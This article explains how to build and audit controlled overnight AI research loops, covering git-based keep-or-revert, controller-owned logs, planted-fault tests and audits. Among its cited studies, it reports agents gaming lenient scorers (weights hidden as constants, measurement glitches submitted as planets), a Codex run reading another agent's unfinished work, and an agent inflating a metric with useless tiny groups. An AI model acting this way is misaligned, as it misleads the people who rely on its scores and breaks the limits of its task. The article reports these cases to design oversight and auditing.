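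Under a vague rule, the agent that wrote an edit also decides whether it is "hacky". It could treat the same edit differently in two sessions, and nobody could tell why from the log. The controller can at least calculate the added length itself and record it beside the gain.

A penalty can also block changes whose benefits come only with later edits. Suppose an agent reorganises the attention code so that later edits can make it faster, adding 40 lines with no immediate gain. The formula requires an immediate gain of more than 0.002 plus the margin, so the loop rejects the change. A loop can stay with its first idea even without a penalty on length. In Smith's project, the first iteration produced a well-known compression method, and the next nine all extended it. One remedy is to let the agent test a reorganisation and the first edit that builds on it as a single candidate. Another is to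 leave the penalty off for most of the night and reserve the last 10 or 20 trials for deletions.

Penalising complexity is most dangerous when it leads an agent to delete code that matters only when something goes wrong. In Verdent's paraphrase of Karpathy's rule, deleting code without losing performance is "always a win". Deleting the check in `train.py` that stops a run with a bad training loss would count as an improvement under this rule, because it shortens the file and leaves the score of a healthy run unchanged. The next broken candidate would then run for its full five minutes.

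*The Order Is the Guarantee* recommends treating a model's suggested deletions as proposals that need separate evidence. For a training script, the evidence should include a few deliberately broken runs, since ordinary scores can't reveal a missing safeguard. Keeping essential checks in the controller is safer still, because the agent can't delete them there and they don't count towards the file's length.

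### A second objective

Failure-First objects that the simplicity rule gives the agent an implicit second objective, which may conflict with the score and create conditions for deception. It offers no experimental evidence, but the conflict did appear in *SlopCodeBench*, where the anti-slop prompt cut GPT 5.5's share of passed checkpoints by more than a third.

Even without the simplicity rule, the agent would have more than one objective, because `program.md` also asks it to limit GPU memory, while allowing some increase for a meaningful gain. The deception Failure-First warns about is most plausible when the agent both judges the trade-off and reports its own reasons, because it can justify almost any decision by appealing to one goal or the other. If the controller applies a fixed formula, the agent doesn't judge the trade-off. It could still game the line count, but a reviewer can see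 that in the diff. The log should list the gain and the added lines separately, so that a person who disagrees with the penalty per line can work out which decisions would change.

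## Keeping and reverting changes with git

After rejecting a candidate, the loop has to restore the incumbent exactly, and it may do this 80 times in a night. Autoresearch uses git, a program that records versions of a project's files. A commit is one saved version, with a short message and a link to the commit before it. A branch is a label on the newest commit in a line of work, and it moves forward with each new commit. A reset moves the label back to an older commit, while a revert adds a new commit that undoes an earlier one.

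### The procedure, command by command

The agent first creates a branch for the session, so that the project's main version stays untouched. In outline, it then works like this:

```
once, before the session:
    git switch -c autoresearch/mar5

for each trial:
    edit train.py
    git add train.py
    git commit -m "halve the batch size"
    run train.py and read the score
    add a row to results.tsv
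    if the score is better: do nothing
    else: git reset --hard HEAD~1
```

The agent commits each edit before the run, so if the score improves, the edit is already on the branch. Otherwise, `git reset --hard HEAD~1` removes it. dgallitelli's *The autoresearch pattern* gives this command for trials that crash or score worse. `HEAD` is git's name for the current commit, and `HEAD~1` is the one before it. According to Git's manual, `--hard` overwrites the project's files with the versions in the older commit and removes any tracked files that the older commit doesn't contain.

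Undoing a failed change by going back exactly one commit can restore the wrong version. If a candidate crashes, the agent commits a repair, and the repaired version crashes too, going back one commit restores the first broken version instead of the incumbent. If the agent did not commit before the run, the same command removes the last improvement it kept. Recording the incumbent's commit ID and resetting to it is safer.

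The results table, `results.tsv`, has a row for every trial, including failures. It has to stay untracked (not recorded by git) because a hard reset generally leaves untracked files alone. A message on git's mailing list, *Re: Git reset --hard with staged changes*, explains that a new file survives a hard reset, but once someone has added it to git, the next hard reset deletes it. An agent that follows the common habit of adding every changed file before a commit would therefore lose its table at the next reset. If older commits already contain the table, the reset restores an old copy without the latest rows. Each failed trial would then lose its row, making the search look more successful than it was.

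### Two different histories

Suppose the incumbent is commit A. The agent tries B, which scores worse, then C, which scores better, then D, which scores worse. Resetting and reverting lead to the same files but different histories:

| Method | Commits on the branch at the end |
|---|---|
| Reset | A, C |
| Revert | A, B, undo B, C, D, undo D |

The reset history is easier to read because each commit is one kept change. After 40 trials with nine kept changes, it has nine new commits, while the revert history has 71. But the reset history omits the failed changes. Their commits usually still exist for a while, and Coddy's *git reset hard* explains how to find them with `git reflog`, which lists where `HEAD` has been. That list is local to one copy of the repository, and git eventually deletes old entries, so it is a poor archive. A simple remedy, similar to an example in Git's manual, is to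 label each failed commit before the reset.

Revert is more useful when a kept change turns out to be bad much later. The O'Reilly article describes an earlier case in which 15 agents each rewrote one prompt template. Thirteen templates came back improved, but a manual review found subtle faults in three of them. One agent had removed a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had documented why it was there. If each rewrite has its own commit, a person can revert those three and keep the other ten. Resetting to a point before the first faulty rewrite would also discard every good one that came after it. A revert can still need manual work if later edits changed the same lines.

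### What the commits are good for

Committing each change separately lets a person work out which changes produced the gains. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that designed an image classifier over about ten weeks. The agent tested one change per experiment and made one commit per accepted change. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs rose by 26.9 percentage points. The first accepted change, which added a standard type of layer that the design lacked, produced 21.4 points of that gain. Adjustments to the training settings produced 2.6 points, and the rest came from many small changes.

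These figures depend on the order of the changes, because each measures what an edit added to the program as it was at the time. The smallest gains could also be luck, since two changes each added 0.12 points, or 12 images in 10,000.

Commits also help after a power cut or a crash of the loop itself. However, because the agent commits before the run, the newest commit may be a candidate without a score, and a loop that restarts with that commit as its incumbent would accept it untested. The loop can prevent this with a second label that it moves only when it keeps a change. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also logged its reasons and the exact change before each run and added the result afterwards, so an entry with no result identifies an interrupted trial.

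The commits also form an audit trail, since a reviewer can check out any kept version and run it again. This works only if each commit contains everything that affected the score.

### What git doesn't restore

Git restores the files it tracks. A trial can change much more than that:

| What the trial changed | After a hard reset | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| `train.py` and other tracked files | Restored | The reset itself |
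| New, untracked files | Usually still there | `git clean` or a fresh container |
| Caches outside the project folder | Still there | A fresh container |
| Installed packages | Still installed | A container with fixed versions |
| Running processes | Still running | Deleting the container |
| The agent tool's saved notes | Still there | Clearing them separately |
| Data sent to another machine, money spent | Unchanged | Nothing |

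Tower's *How to remove untracked files with git clean* recommends `git clean` for removing files left over from an abandoned attempt. In autoresearch, the command would also delete the results table, `results.tsv`, unless the project has git ignore it. An older version of Git's manual warns that a hard reset also deletes any untracked files that are in the way of a tracked file it has to write.

Installed packages cause a less visible problem, because resetting the code doesn't remove them. Suppose a candidate installs a newer version of the machine-learning library and then crashes, and the loop resets `train.py`. The next candidate runs with the newer library, completes 3% more training steps and beats the incumbent. The loop logs its edit as an improvement, though the edit may have done nothing. Anyone who later runs the kept commit with the old library gets a worse score and can't tell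 why.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that revise their own software, states the general rule that rollback "covers only effects within its recovery model", meaning the set of things a system has recorded and can put back. Wei and colleagues advise making an agent's memory, caches and learned procedures recoverable as well as its tracked code. Some effects can't be in any recovery model. If a robot runs faulty code and bends something, restoring the old code changes the robot's future movements but doesn't repair the damage. For actions like these, Wei and colleagues recommend separate authorisation and limits on force or spending. An overnight training loop has few such actions as long as its candidates run without a network connection or credentials.

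### The linter that changed a learning rate

In the O'Reilly author's autoresearch session, something outside the loop edited the target file. By morning the agent had run 40 trials, keeping nine and discarding 28, while three had crashed. Validation loss was 5.9% lower, and peak GPU memory had fallen from 44 to 17 gigabytes. But trials 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, so the author started reading the logs.

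A linter, a program that checks code for mistakes and can rewrite it, was running on the rented machine. Every time the agent saved `train.py`, the linter changed `SCALAR_LR`, one of the learning rates, from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent would set the value and commit the file, but the linter would change the file before the run began. Nothing crashed, the scores were plausible, and the agent kept proposing ideas and logging results without ever reporting a problem. The author estimates the loss at about four hours of computing.

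Nine five-minute runs take only 45 minutes of training, so if the estimate is right, the linter had probably been changing the file well before trial 30. It may also have caused the plateau. If the incumbent's score came from a run with a learning rate of 0.5 and each later candidate ran at 0.3, a good edit could lose because of the different rate. Any trial meant to test that learning rate was invalid, because the committed value wasn't the one that ran.

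The agent did check git diffs. A diff between two commits can't show an edit made after the second one, and a comparison of the file with its commit helps only if it happens just before the run. The author plans to add a file integrity check before every experiment, which takes about three lines. Git already stores a hash of each file's contents, so the check can be:

```
expected = git rev-parse COMMIT:train.py
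actual = git hash-object train.py
if actual differs from expected: don't run, and alert a person
```

The linter could still change the file between the check and the start of the run. To prevent that, the controller can copy `train.py` directly from the commit into the trial's container as a read-only file and calculate the hash there. The log should include that hash. Unlike the evaluator's files, which hash checks should show never change, `train.py` changes in every trial, but it must stay the same from the commit to the end of the run.

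### Who may run git

In autoresearch, the agent makes the commits, performs the resets and writes the results table, so its own account is the only record of the overnight run. The agent could damage that record without being dishonest. For example, Git's manual shows how to combine the last five commits into one with two short commands, which is a normal way to tidy up before sharing code. In this loop, doing so would merge five separate gains into a single change that nobody could separate again.

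Making the history read-only, as *FML-bench* does during runs, prevents this, but then something else has to make the commits. The controller can do it in a repository that the agent can't write to:

```
for each trial, the controller:
    copies train.py from the agent's folder
    commits it on top of the incumbent and labels it with the trial number
    adds a "started" line to the log
    runs the committed file in a fresh container and checks its hash
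    adds the score, the decision and the reason to the log
    if it keeps the candidate: moves the "incumbent" label to this commit
    copies the incumbent's train.py back to the agent's folder
```

This arrangement needs neither reset nor revert. The incumbent's branch contains only kept changes, just as it would after resets, and every failed candidate stays available under its own label. The agent can receive a text summary of past trials instead of access to the repository. Askarbekuly and colleagues caught a Codex run reading another agent's unfinished solution in a shared git database, which this restriction would also have prevented.

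The log should be append-only, so programs can add lines but can't change or delete old ones. Linux can enforce this for a single file, and only the root account can remove the restriction. Sending each line to another machine protects the log better, because root access on the first machine doesn't help anyone alter the copy. Wei and colleagues treat the records that determine a result as part of the final assessment, which no candidate may modify.

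A simpler method detects changes without preventing them. Each line of the log includes a hash of the line before it, so if someone edits line 20, it no longer matches the hash in line 21. Someone could hide the edit by rewriting every later line too, so a copy of the latest hash has to be kept somewhere else. Git commits already work this way, since each commit's ID depends on the previous commit's ID. A person who notes the ID of the last commit each morning can tell later whether anyone has rewritten the history up to that point.

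A log kept outside the agent's control makes the scores and decisions trustworthy, but not the agent's descriptions of its edits. An agent can call a change a simplification even if the change also alters the learning rate, so a reviewer still has to compare the description with the diff.

### Why the search gets stuck

Keeping a change only if it improves the score is called hill climbing. This method can get stuck on a low-scoring version of the code, because reaching any better version would first require keeping a change that lowers the score.

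Autoresearch can miss edits that help only in combination. Suppose the current version scores 0.982, where lower is better. A wider model alone scores 0.985, a lower learning rate alone scores 0.984, and both together score 0.975. The loop tries the edits one at a time and rejects both, so it never tests the combination unless the agent thinks to try them together.

Safdar and Saadeldin recorded how a search like this slows down. These are the agent's first 42 experiments on CIFAR-10:

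| Experiments | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 | 0.17 points |

The agent didn't recognise that it was stuck. Accuracy rose again, from 95.1% to 96.6%, after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and permission to make larger code changes. They also rewrote the instructions at the same time, so it's impossible to tell which change helped. In a later phase on a larger set of images, the agent accepted a new component and then proposed five narrow variations of it, all of which failed. Its notes from that stretch include advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small variation.

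Safdar and Saadeldin blame the keep-or-revert rule for most of the agent's caution, since it forbids returning to an earlier branch or developing two designs side by side. Some of the caution seemed to come from the agent itself, which made only safe proposals for a while after each bold attempt failed, even when the instructions allowed another. They judged the split between these two causes from one run of one agent. They suggest requiring an untried mechanism every few experiments and keeping several incumbents with different designs, but they didn't test either idea.

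### Fork-and-flush

In *Fork-and-Flush*, a Microsoft Research study from October, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help agents that get stuck on similar approaches. They first ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The runs levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and more computing didn't close the gaps. They mapped the submitted programs by how similar their approaches were and found that each run stayed mostly in one area, which they call an idea basin. Periodically summarising the agents' conversations to save space didn't get the runs out of their basins.

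Their remedy copies the agent's files to several new agents and clears the conversation. In the version they tested:

1. Four agents start from nothing, and each uses about 6% of the budget. The one with the best score becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until the run has used 33% of the budget.
3. Four new agents start from copies of the leader's files, with no memory of its conversation. Each uses another 6%, and the best becomes the new leader.
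4. The same happens at 66%, and the last leader uses whatever remains.

They compared this with one long run and with the best of four separate runs, each using a quarter of the budget. All three methods had the same total budget for the language model, about $60 to $1,000 per run depending on the task. The 13 tasks included packing shapes, scheduling jobs and designing a small image classifier. To average across tasks, Cai and colleagues rescaled each task's scores to a range from 0 to 1:

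| Method | Average rescaled score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush had a relative gain of 66.0% over single runs and 44.4% over the best of four. It had the best average on 12 tasks but scored lower than the single run on a code-breaking problem. Rescaling makes some small gains look larger than they were. For example, the raw averages on one task were 72.81 and 72.59. But on two other tasks, fork-and-flush roughly doubled the single run's score.

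Both parts of the method, clearing the conversation and forking, improved the average score. On 11 of the tasks, the single run averaged 0.45, compared with 0.55 for clearing alone, 0.57 for forking alone, and 0.71 for both together. In a shape-packing run, three of the four new agents stayed close to the leader's approach. The fourth moved 43 times as far as a typical step in a single run, and its line of work finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

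Git makes forking simple, since four branches can start from the same commit. But the method suits autoresearch less well than these tasks, whose graders always give the same program the same score. `val_bpb` varies with the seed, so the best of four branches may just be the luckiest. Each new agent would also get only six trials in a night of 100. At the rate in Karpathy's launch chart, it would keep about one change, which is little basis for choosing a leader. Fork-and-flush makes more sense over several days or on several GPUs, with repeated runs before each choice.

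### Remembering reverted attempts

A loop can also save time by testing more promising edits. In *Rehearse* (July 2026), Ji and Ding studied how well a language model can predict before a run whether an edit will help. They took 366 pairs of edits from the public logs of another automated research system. In most pairs, one edit had worked and the other hadn't. The model saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same edit both times.

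Early in a search, 82.8% of the model's verdicts were right. Once the program had accumulated three or more successful changes, only 56.9% were right, which is little better than chance. The model also gave verdicts more often later in the search, on 85% of pairs compared with 76% early on.

Late decisions may simply be harder, since the obvious improvements have gone. In the same logs, the share of edits that helped fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth onward, and the average gain from 3.6% to 0.3%. With gains that small, some edits probably counted as successes by luck. But neither explanation can account for the whole drop, because giving the model a record of earlier attempts reversed it:

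| What the model saw about earlier attempts | Late verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% |
| The full history | 70.8% |
| A summary of the history | 80.9% |
| Only similar attempts, one line each | 83.5% |

Each line in the best version contains only the change and whether it worked. Accuracy fell to 78.9% when Ji and Ding removed the failed attempts, and to 76.1% when they kept only the failed ones. A reset erases failed attempts from the branch, so a loop that uses them has to read them from the log.

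The record is useful for comparing ideas, but not as a list of forbidden directions. In one search, lowering a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 made the score worse, while raising it in three steps to 0.35 improved the score each time. A ban on changing weight decay after the first failure would have blocked all three improvements. Ji and Ding also tried a simple rule that picks whichever edit is less like past failures. It reached a decision in only 23 late cases and was right in 47.8% of them.

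They then used the method in live searches of 100 training runs each. At every step the agent proposed five edits, compared them in pairs and ran the winner. On Karpathy's training code, with 30 minutes per run and five searches per method, the average improvements were:

| Method | Improvement in `val_bpb` |
|---|---|
| Propose one edit and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose five and run the first | 6.9% |
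| Propose five and run the predicted best | 8.4% |
| The same, with the record of similar attempts | 10.7% |

The method also did better on an image task and a forecasting task, finishing ahead in nine of ten paired searches. The comparison counts training runs but not the 20 extra model calls per step. Those calls add little time to a 30-minute run on a GPU, but could take longer than the trial itself in a loop that times a small function for one second.

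Fork-and-flush improves results by erasing an agent's conversation, while the agents in the Carnegie Mellon study did much worse without their shared record. The two findings are compatible if seeing past outcomes helps an agent and rereading old reasoning tends to hold it back. Ji and Ding's results fit this, because adding the recorded reasons for failure lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 80.6%. But when Safdar and Saadeldin briefly dropped the log template that made their agent write down its reasons, its decisions got worse. Writing a reason may help an agent think before a run even if reading it later doesn't. The controller can store the full entry for human reviewers and show the agent only the edit and its result.

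## Testing the guardrails and auditing the results

Most guardrails have nothing to stop during an ordinary run, so a broken one can go unnoticed until it is needed. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a trial run that researchers did before a larger experiment with AI agents. In 65.5 hours, two agents exposed more than a dozen cases in which a success signal referred to the wrong thing. One simulation exited normally after a fatal error. Another program would have supplied the wrong database and reported it as verified. Nobody had tested the watchdog for hung jobs on a live process. The researchers then adopted a rule to judge a step's success only by what it had produced.

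### Planting faults before launch

A builder can look for such defects by planting a known fault for each guardrail to catch. A person should submit the faulty candidates directly to the controller, because an agent might repair them before submitting them.

| Guardrail | Planted fault | What the loop must do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit limits | A forbidden edit, such as a changed comment in `prepare.py` | Reject the candidate before it runs and log the reason |
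| File protection | A candidate that tries to write to a dummy file in the protected folder | Block the write and leave the file's hash unchanged |
| Sandbox | A candidate that tries to open a web page, and one that needs more memory than the limit | Refuse the connection, and end only the candidate that ran out of memory |
| Time limit | A run that never ends | Delete the container, record "timed out" with no score and start the next trial |
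| Cap on trials | A fourth trial when the cap is three | Refuse to start it |
| Score reading | Malformed scores: two score lines, `nan` and a number cut short | Record a failure with no score and restore the incumbent |
| Rule for keeping changes | A change that does nothing, such as a renamed variable | Revert it |
| Complexity limit | A candidate that exceeds the cap on length | Revert it, even if its score is better |
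| Crash handling | An error halfway through training | Log the crash, send the agent a short extract and restore the incumbent exactly |
| Git | A change to `train.py` after the commit, like the linter's in the O'Reilly author's session | Refuse to run the file and alert a person |
| Restart | A controller that someone stops in the middle of a trial | Resume from the incumbent and mark the trial as unfinished |

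The person should then check the machine as well as the log. After the endless run, the process must be gone and the GPU's memory must be free, regardless of what is in the log. Most of these tests take seconds if the controller temporarily uses a short time limit.

The do-nothing change needs more runs, because a rule that wrongly keeps half of all useless edits would still have a 50% chance of reverting it in a single run. Twenty runs take 100 minutes of training. If the rule requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations and the controller has measured the noise correctly, about one of the 20 runs should clear the margin by luck. The chance of four or more clearing it is only 1.6%, so that result probably means the controller has underestimated the noise or has the wrong average for the incumbent.

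A loop that rejected everything would pass nearly all these tests, so the builder also has to plant a real improvement. One way is to cut the learning rate in `train.py` to a tenth, make that version the incumbent and submit the original file as the candidate, which the loop must keep. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of automated search for ranking programs, recommends a related test before the loop starts. The builder measures the noise, then uses one hand-built candidate to confirm that the search can produce effects larger than the noise.

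The largest candidate the rules allow is also worth testing. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which Amazon ran more than 220 autoresearch-style experiments on its book recommendations. In one run, the agent made batches ten times larger, and the evaluator could no longer finish within its 600-second limit. Eleven consecutive experiments out of the run's 30 failed this way before a person intervened. The time limit worked each time, but nothing stopped the loop from repeating the failure. A controller could pause after three identical failures in a row and run the unedited program, which would show whether the candidates or the loop itself had broken.

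Builders who let the controller update its noise estimate during the night need one more test. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied automated searches for trading strategies in which the score needed for acceptance depends on the number of trials and the spread of their scores. More trials raise the bar, because the luckiest of many is luckier than the luckiest of few. But a trial with an average score also narrows the spread, which lowers the bar. After *N* trials, one more average trial changes the bar by a fraction of about

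−(1 / 2*N*) × (1 − 1 / ln *N*)

For *N* = 50, the fall is about 0.7%. An agent that submits many mediocre near-copies could therefore make its best result easier to accept, perhaps unintentionally. Gençay proposes two remedies, a minimum spread fixed in advance and a bar that can never fall. To test either one, the builder can submit ten near-copies of the incumbent and check that the bar hasn't dropped below the permitted level.

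### Calibration cases

Planted faults test how the loop reacts. Calibration cases test the evaluator, by giving it models or programs whose correct scores the builder already knows. For autoresearch, four would cover the main risks:

| Case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A model that gives every token the same probability | 13 × (number of tokens) / (number of bytes), or about 3.25 |
| One saved model, scored twice | The same score both times, apart from rounding |
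| Two saved models, trained for one minute and for five | A lower score for the five-minute model |
| A model that can see the token it should predict | A score far below 0.80, which stops the loop |

The equal-probability model is useful because its correct score can be calculated directly. If the evaluator failed to convert nats to bits, for instance, this model would score about 2.25 instead of 3.25. Nobody would notice the error in an ordinary log, since every score would be too low by the same proportion.

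Statistical tests can't replace the model that sees the answers. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier study, *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026), in which Gençay planted a trading rule that had access to future prices. The rule passed both of the study's statistical checks for overfitting. This makes sense because such checks test whether a result is too good to be luck, and the rule's results came from using future prices.

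### The Infinity Machine

The October 2026 paper on the *Infinity Machine* describes a loop that combines most of these guardrails. Its developer, Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, applied it to 14 problems in six days, including quantum circuits, a small language model and a search for planets. The model use cost about $180. AI agents propose solutions, and the system can also edit its "genome", which contains its prompts, tools and notes. A protected core, called the "kernel", contains the scorers, hidden test data, budget and history.

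| Guardrail | Setting |
|---|---|
| Protected files | Every kernel file must stay identical, byte for byte |
| Size of a genome edit | At most 12 files |
| Sandbox | A fresh container for every agent run and every scoring run, with the network off by default |
| Spending | $4 per agent run by default, checked before each call to the model, and a budget for the session |
| Noise band | Reject a genome edit if it lowers the score by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks |
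| Running cost | Reject a genome edit that costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent |
| Human review | Hold any genome edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 |

Task scores run from 0 to 1. The noise band and the review threshold apply only to edits of the system's own prompts and tools, not to solutions. The band tolerates small losses, whereas a margin for noise in autoresearch requires a gain. So a useless edit can pass, and a series of edits that each lost 0.02 could add up to a serious decline.

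These two settings have had little testing. The full gate evaluated only one edit that the system had written for itself, a set of four lessons from earlier runs. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the cost doubled, so the gate rejected the edit. All the discoveries came from the original genome.

The solutions had a weaker point, which was the scorers. Agents gamed lenient ones four times, usually within one iteration:

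- In a contest to build the smallest model that can add, an agent moved four of the model's weights into the program as constants, where the scorer didn't count them.
- A formula that gave partial credit ranked an unconfirmed quantum code above a confirmed one.
- In the search for planets, agents submitted glitches in the measurements as planets crossing their stars.
- After the developer tightened that scorer, an agent found a type of claim with no limit on credit and submitted hundreds.

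None of these required access to a protected file. Hidden test data helps only if it differs from what the agent can optimise. On problems without such data, the system's "private" score came from the same scorer as the public one, so any mistake in the scorer affected both. In two of the four cases, the agent had described the loophole in its notes or final message before the developer found it in the scores. Reading these takes little effort and can reveal a loophole early, though it depends on the agent being open about what it did.

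The system also ran three times without human help after launch. One agent chose the problem and wrote the scorer, the kernel tested the scorer on calibration cases, and another agent tried to fool it. In the first run, the auditing agent prevented a false discovery by finding that the problem's "record" of 215 was out of date, since someone had already published 223.

In another run, every check missed a score that pointed the wrong way. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known design used 180. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order:

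| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (an older design) | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The calibration cases confirmed that the scorer counted correctly, but not that designs with fewer comparisons scored higher. The auditing agent read the range as its author had meant it. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 didn't match, but didn't find out why. No agent found a design with 179 comparisons, so the error didn't affect the results. If one had, the loop would have treated it as a step backwards. The developer had made the same mistake himself on a chip-design task and caught it before any agent ran. He now recommends checking that better calibration cases get better scores, as the one-minute and five-minute models do above.

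The chip task had another scoring fault that a calibration case would have exposed. The score reached its maximum of 1 when a design used half the original energy. The first two agents both beat that, so later agents could not raise the score, and one returned its starting design unchanged. A scoring range should extend well past the best result anyone expects.

All of this is one developer's account of his own system. He didn't repeat any experiments with new seeds or search the agents' records systematically for attempts to escape. He also didn't run versions with a guardrail removed, so the paper can't show how much any one guardrail contributed. The failures he reports are probably the most reliable part, since he had no reason to invent them.

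### Reading the largest jumps

After a session, the audit should start with the kept changes that improved the score most. They account for most of the total gain, and an evaluation error can produce a much larger jump than a legitimate edit.

Some errors leave a program running normally. *RankEvolve* (Yan, 2026) calls these silent critical defects. Its examples, from agents that edit ranking models, include code that leaks held-out data into training, omits a normalisation step, stops part of the model from learning, or never switches between training and evaluation. The best agents in Yan's tests combined several commercial products, including Claude Code and Codex, that reviewed and repaired one another's work. They implemented 62.5% of changes correctly, compared with 45.8% for the best single product, but still had a silent critical-defect rate of 10.4%.

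That rate doesn't apply directly to autoresearch, where most edits are simpler. Most such defects would make the score worse, so the loop would revert them, but leaks improve it. Suppose that two of 100 candidates leak validation data and the loop keeps both, along with 15% of the other 98. Leaks then make up 2% of the trials but about 12% of the kept changes. Rerunning the kept changes with new seeds won't reveal the leaks, nor will a statistical rule such as REUSE, because a leak improves the score every time.

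The reviewer has to check the code for anything that touches the validation data and for special cases like the verse numbers that Codex memorised. In *The search relevance factory*, Turnbull (2026) warns of the same problem in search engines, where an agent can fill the code with rules for particular queries, such as those containing the word "shoe".

An AI reviewer can help read the code but shouldn't decide whether to accept it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each judged 2,180 pieces of agent-written code, half of which were wrong, and none distinguished correct code from wrong code well. The lenient reviewers, which included all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

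Reviewers do better with more evidence. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden errors in the method of AI-run research. Half the cases were faulty, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time with only the finished paper and 81.5% of the time with the files from the work itself. For autoresearch, that means giving any reviewer the diffs and the controller's log as well as the agent's summary.

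### New seeds and removed changes

The next step is to run the original program and the final version with seeds that the search never used. Five runs of each take 50 minutes of training. The difference between their average scores is a much better estimate of the night's gain than the last score in the log.

In Chandran and colleagues' audit at Amazon, the agent's best model scored 6.90% on a measure of how often its six recommendations included the customer's next purchase, compared with 3.79% for a version that engineers had tuned by hand. The auditors tested the model on new dates, which served the same purpose as new seeds. It averaged 6.18% over 11 dates, which is 1.63 times the hand-tuned score, down from 1.82 times. The gain is still large, but nearly a quarter of the measured increase had come from reporting the best date.

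Chandran and colleagues also retested each important design choice on a larger dataset before building on it, and a person checked the results between runs. Those checks caught a problem in a second system, which sorted books into groups. The agent had raised the score for similarity within each group by making the groups ever smaller, until many at the deepest levels held a single book. No rerun would have found this problem, because the score was accurate and repeatable even though the grouping was useless to a customer. The team added other measures and limited the number of levels, but they still consider the problem unsolved because the agent never checks whether the score is the right one to improve.

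To find out which kept changes matter, the auditor can remove them from the final version one at a time. If removing a change doesn't worsen the score, the change probably isn't needed. With 15 kept changes and three runs for each, this takes 45 runs, or three hours and 45 minutes. With only three runs per change, the auditor can detect only large effects, because the difference between two averages of three has a standard deviation of 0.82 times the seed noise. It may be more useful to test the biggest changes separately and remove all the small ones together.

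Removing one change at a time can mislead when two changes do the same job. Suppose one edit adds a warm-up, another lowers the starting learning rate, and either is enough to keep early training stable. Both look useless when removed individually, but removing them together ruins the run. Before deleting several changes, the auditor has to test the program with all of them removed at once.

Testing the opposite of a change is a useful check that takes little extra work. In one of Zhang's searches for trading rules, the four rules that passed the first stage all used the same signal, but some bought after prices had fallen for 20 days and others after prices had risen for 20 days. The signal was worthless, and the rules had passed only because the market was rising. If an agent attributes a gain to raising a setting, the auditor can try lowering it by the same amount. If both changes seem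 to help, the cause is probably luck or some other difference between the runs.

### One use of the final holdout

The final holdout is used only after all decisions about what to keep are made. If the auditor looks at the holdout and then changes the program, the holdout becomes another validation set.

Zhang's *Hard to Fool* (November 2026) adapts the autoresearch idea to trading. A language model proposes trading rules, and trusted code tests them on past prices. The system accepts a rule only if it passes a whole set of tests, such as making a profit after costs, so a good score on one test is not enough. One measure Zhang reports is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, scaled to a year. A higher ratio means a steadier profit. For example, a strategy that earns 12% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points,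 has a ratio of 2.

The data has three consecutive parts: discovery, validation and the holdout. In one search, the model proposed a rule that in effect sold insurance against a fall in QQQ, a fund that follows large technology shares. The rule sold this insurance only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and only when its price was high enough.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
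| Profit per trade, as a share of the contract's width | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Number of trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The rule passed every test in discovery and validation, and eight of nine on the holdout. On the holdout it made a small profit even with doubled costs, but it lost money in one half of the period. The system rejected the rule because of the one failed test.

The fall from 3.34 to 0.26 could be partly due to chance or to a change in the market, so it doesn't prove that the rule is worthless. The validation and holdout periods each cover about six months, and a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of at least 1/√0.5, or about 1.4. The 3.34 had looked like strong evidence, but it was subject to the same uncertainty.

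Falls like this are common in trading searches. *AutoAlphaBench* (2026) compared average Sharpe ratios during development and on later data in 26 sets of searches by AI agents, and the later average was lower in all 26. Gençay found that the reporting rule also matters. All 16 searches that had to report their best strategy did so, while 36 of the 37 that could also report nothing reported nothing. Gençay could not show that the strategies chosen in either group made money on new data. An audit likewise needs to allow "no improvement" as a result.

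Zhang's software ensures that the holdout is used only once. The search stops before the last stage and can't open it. When a person asks for the holdout, the system first writes a permanent receipt, so the request counts as the one use even if the system crashes straight afterwards. The file that defined the QQQ rule had been in a temporary folder and was gone when the time came to test the rule. Zhang had to rebuild the file and confirm that it reproduced the discovery result to six decimals before opening the holdout. After this case, Zhang made the software keep the exact version of each rule with its log.

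In another search, Zhang did not test on the holdout because every rule had already failed validation. No holdout result could have changed the decision, and testing on it would have wasted clean data.

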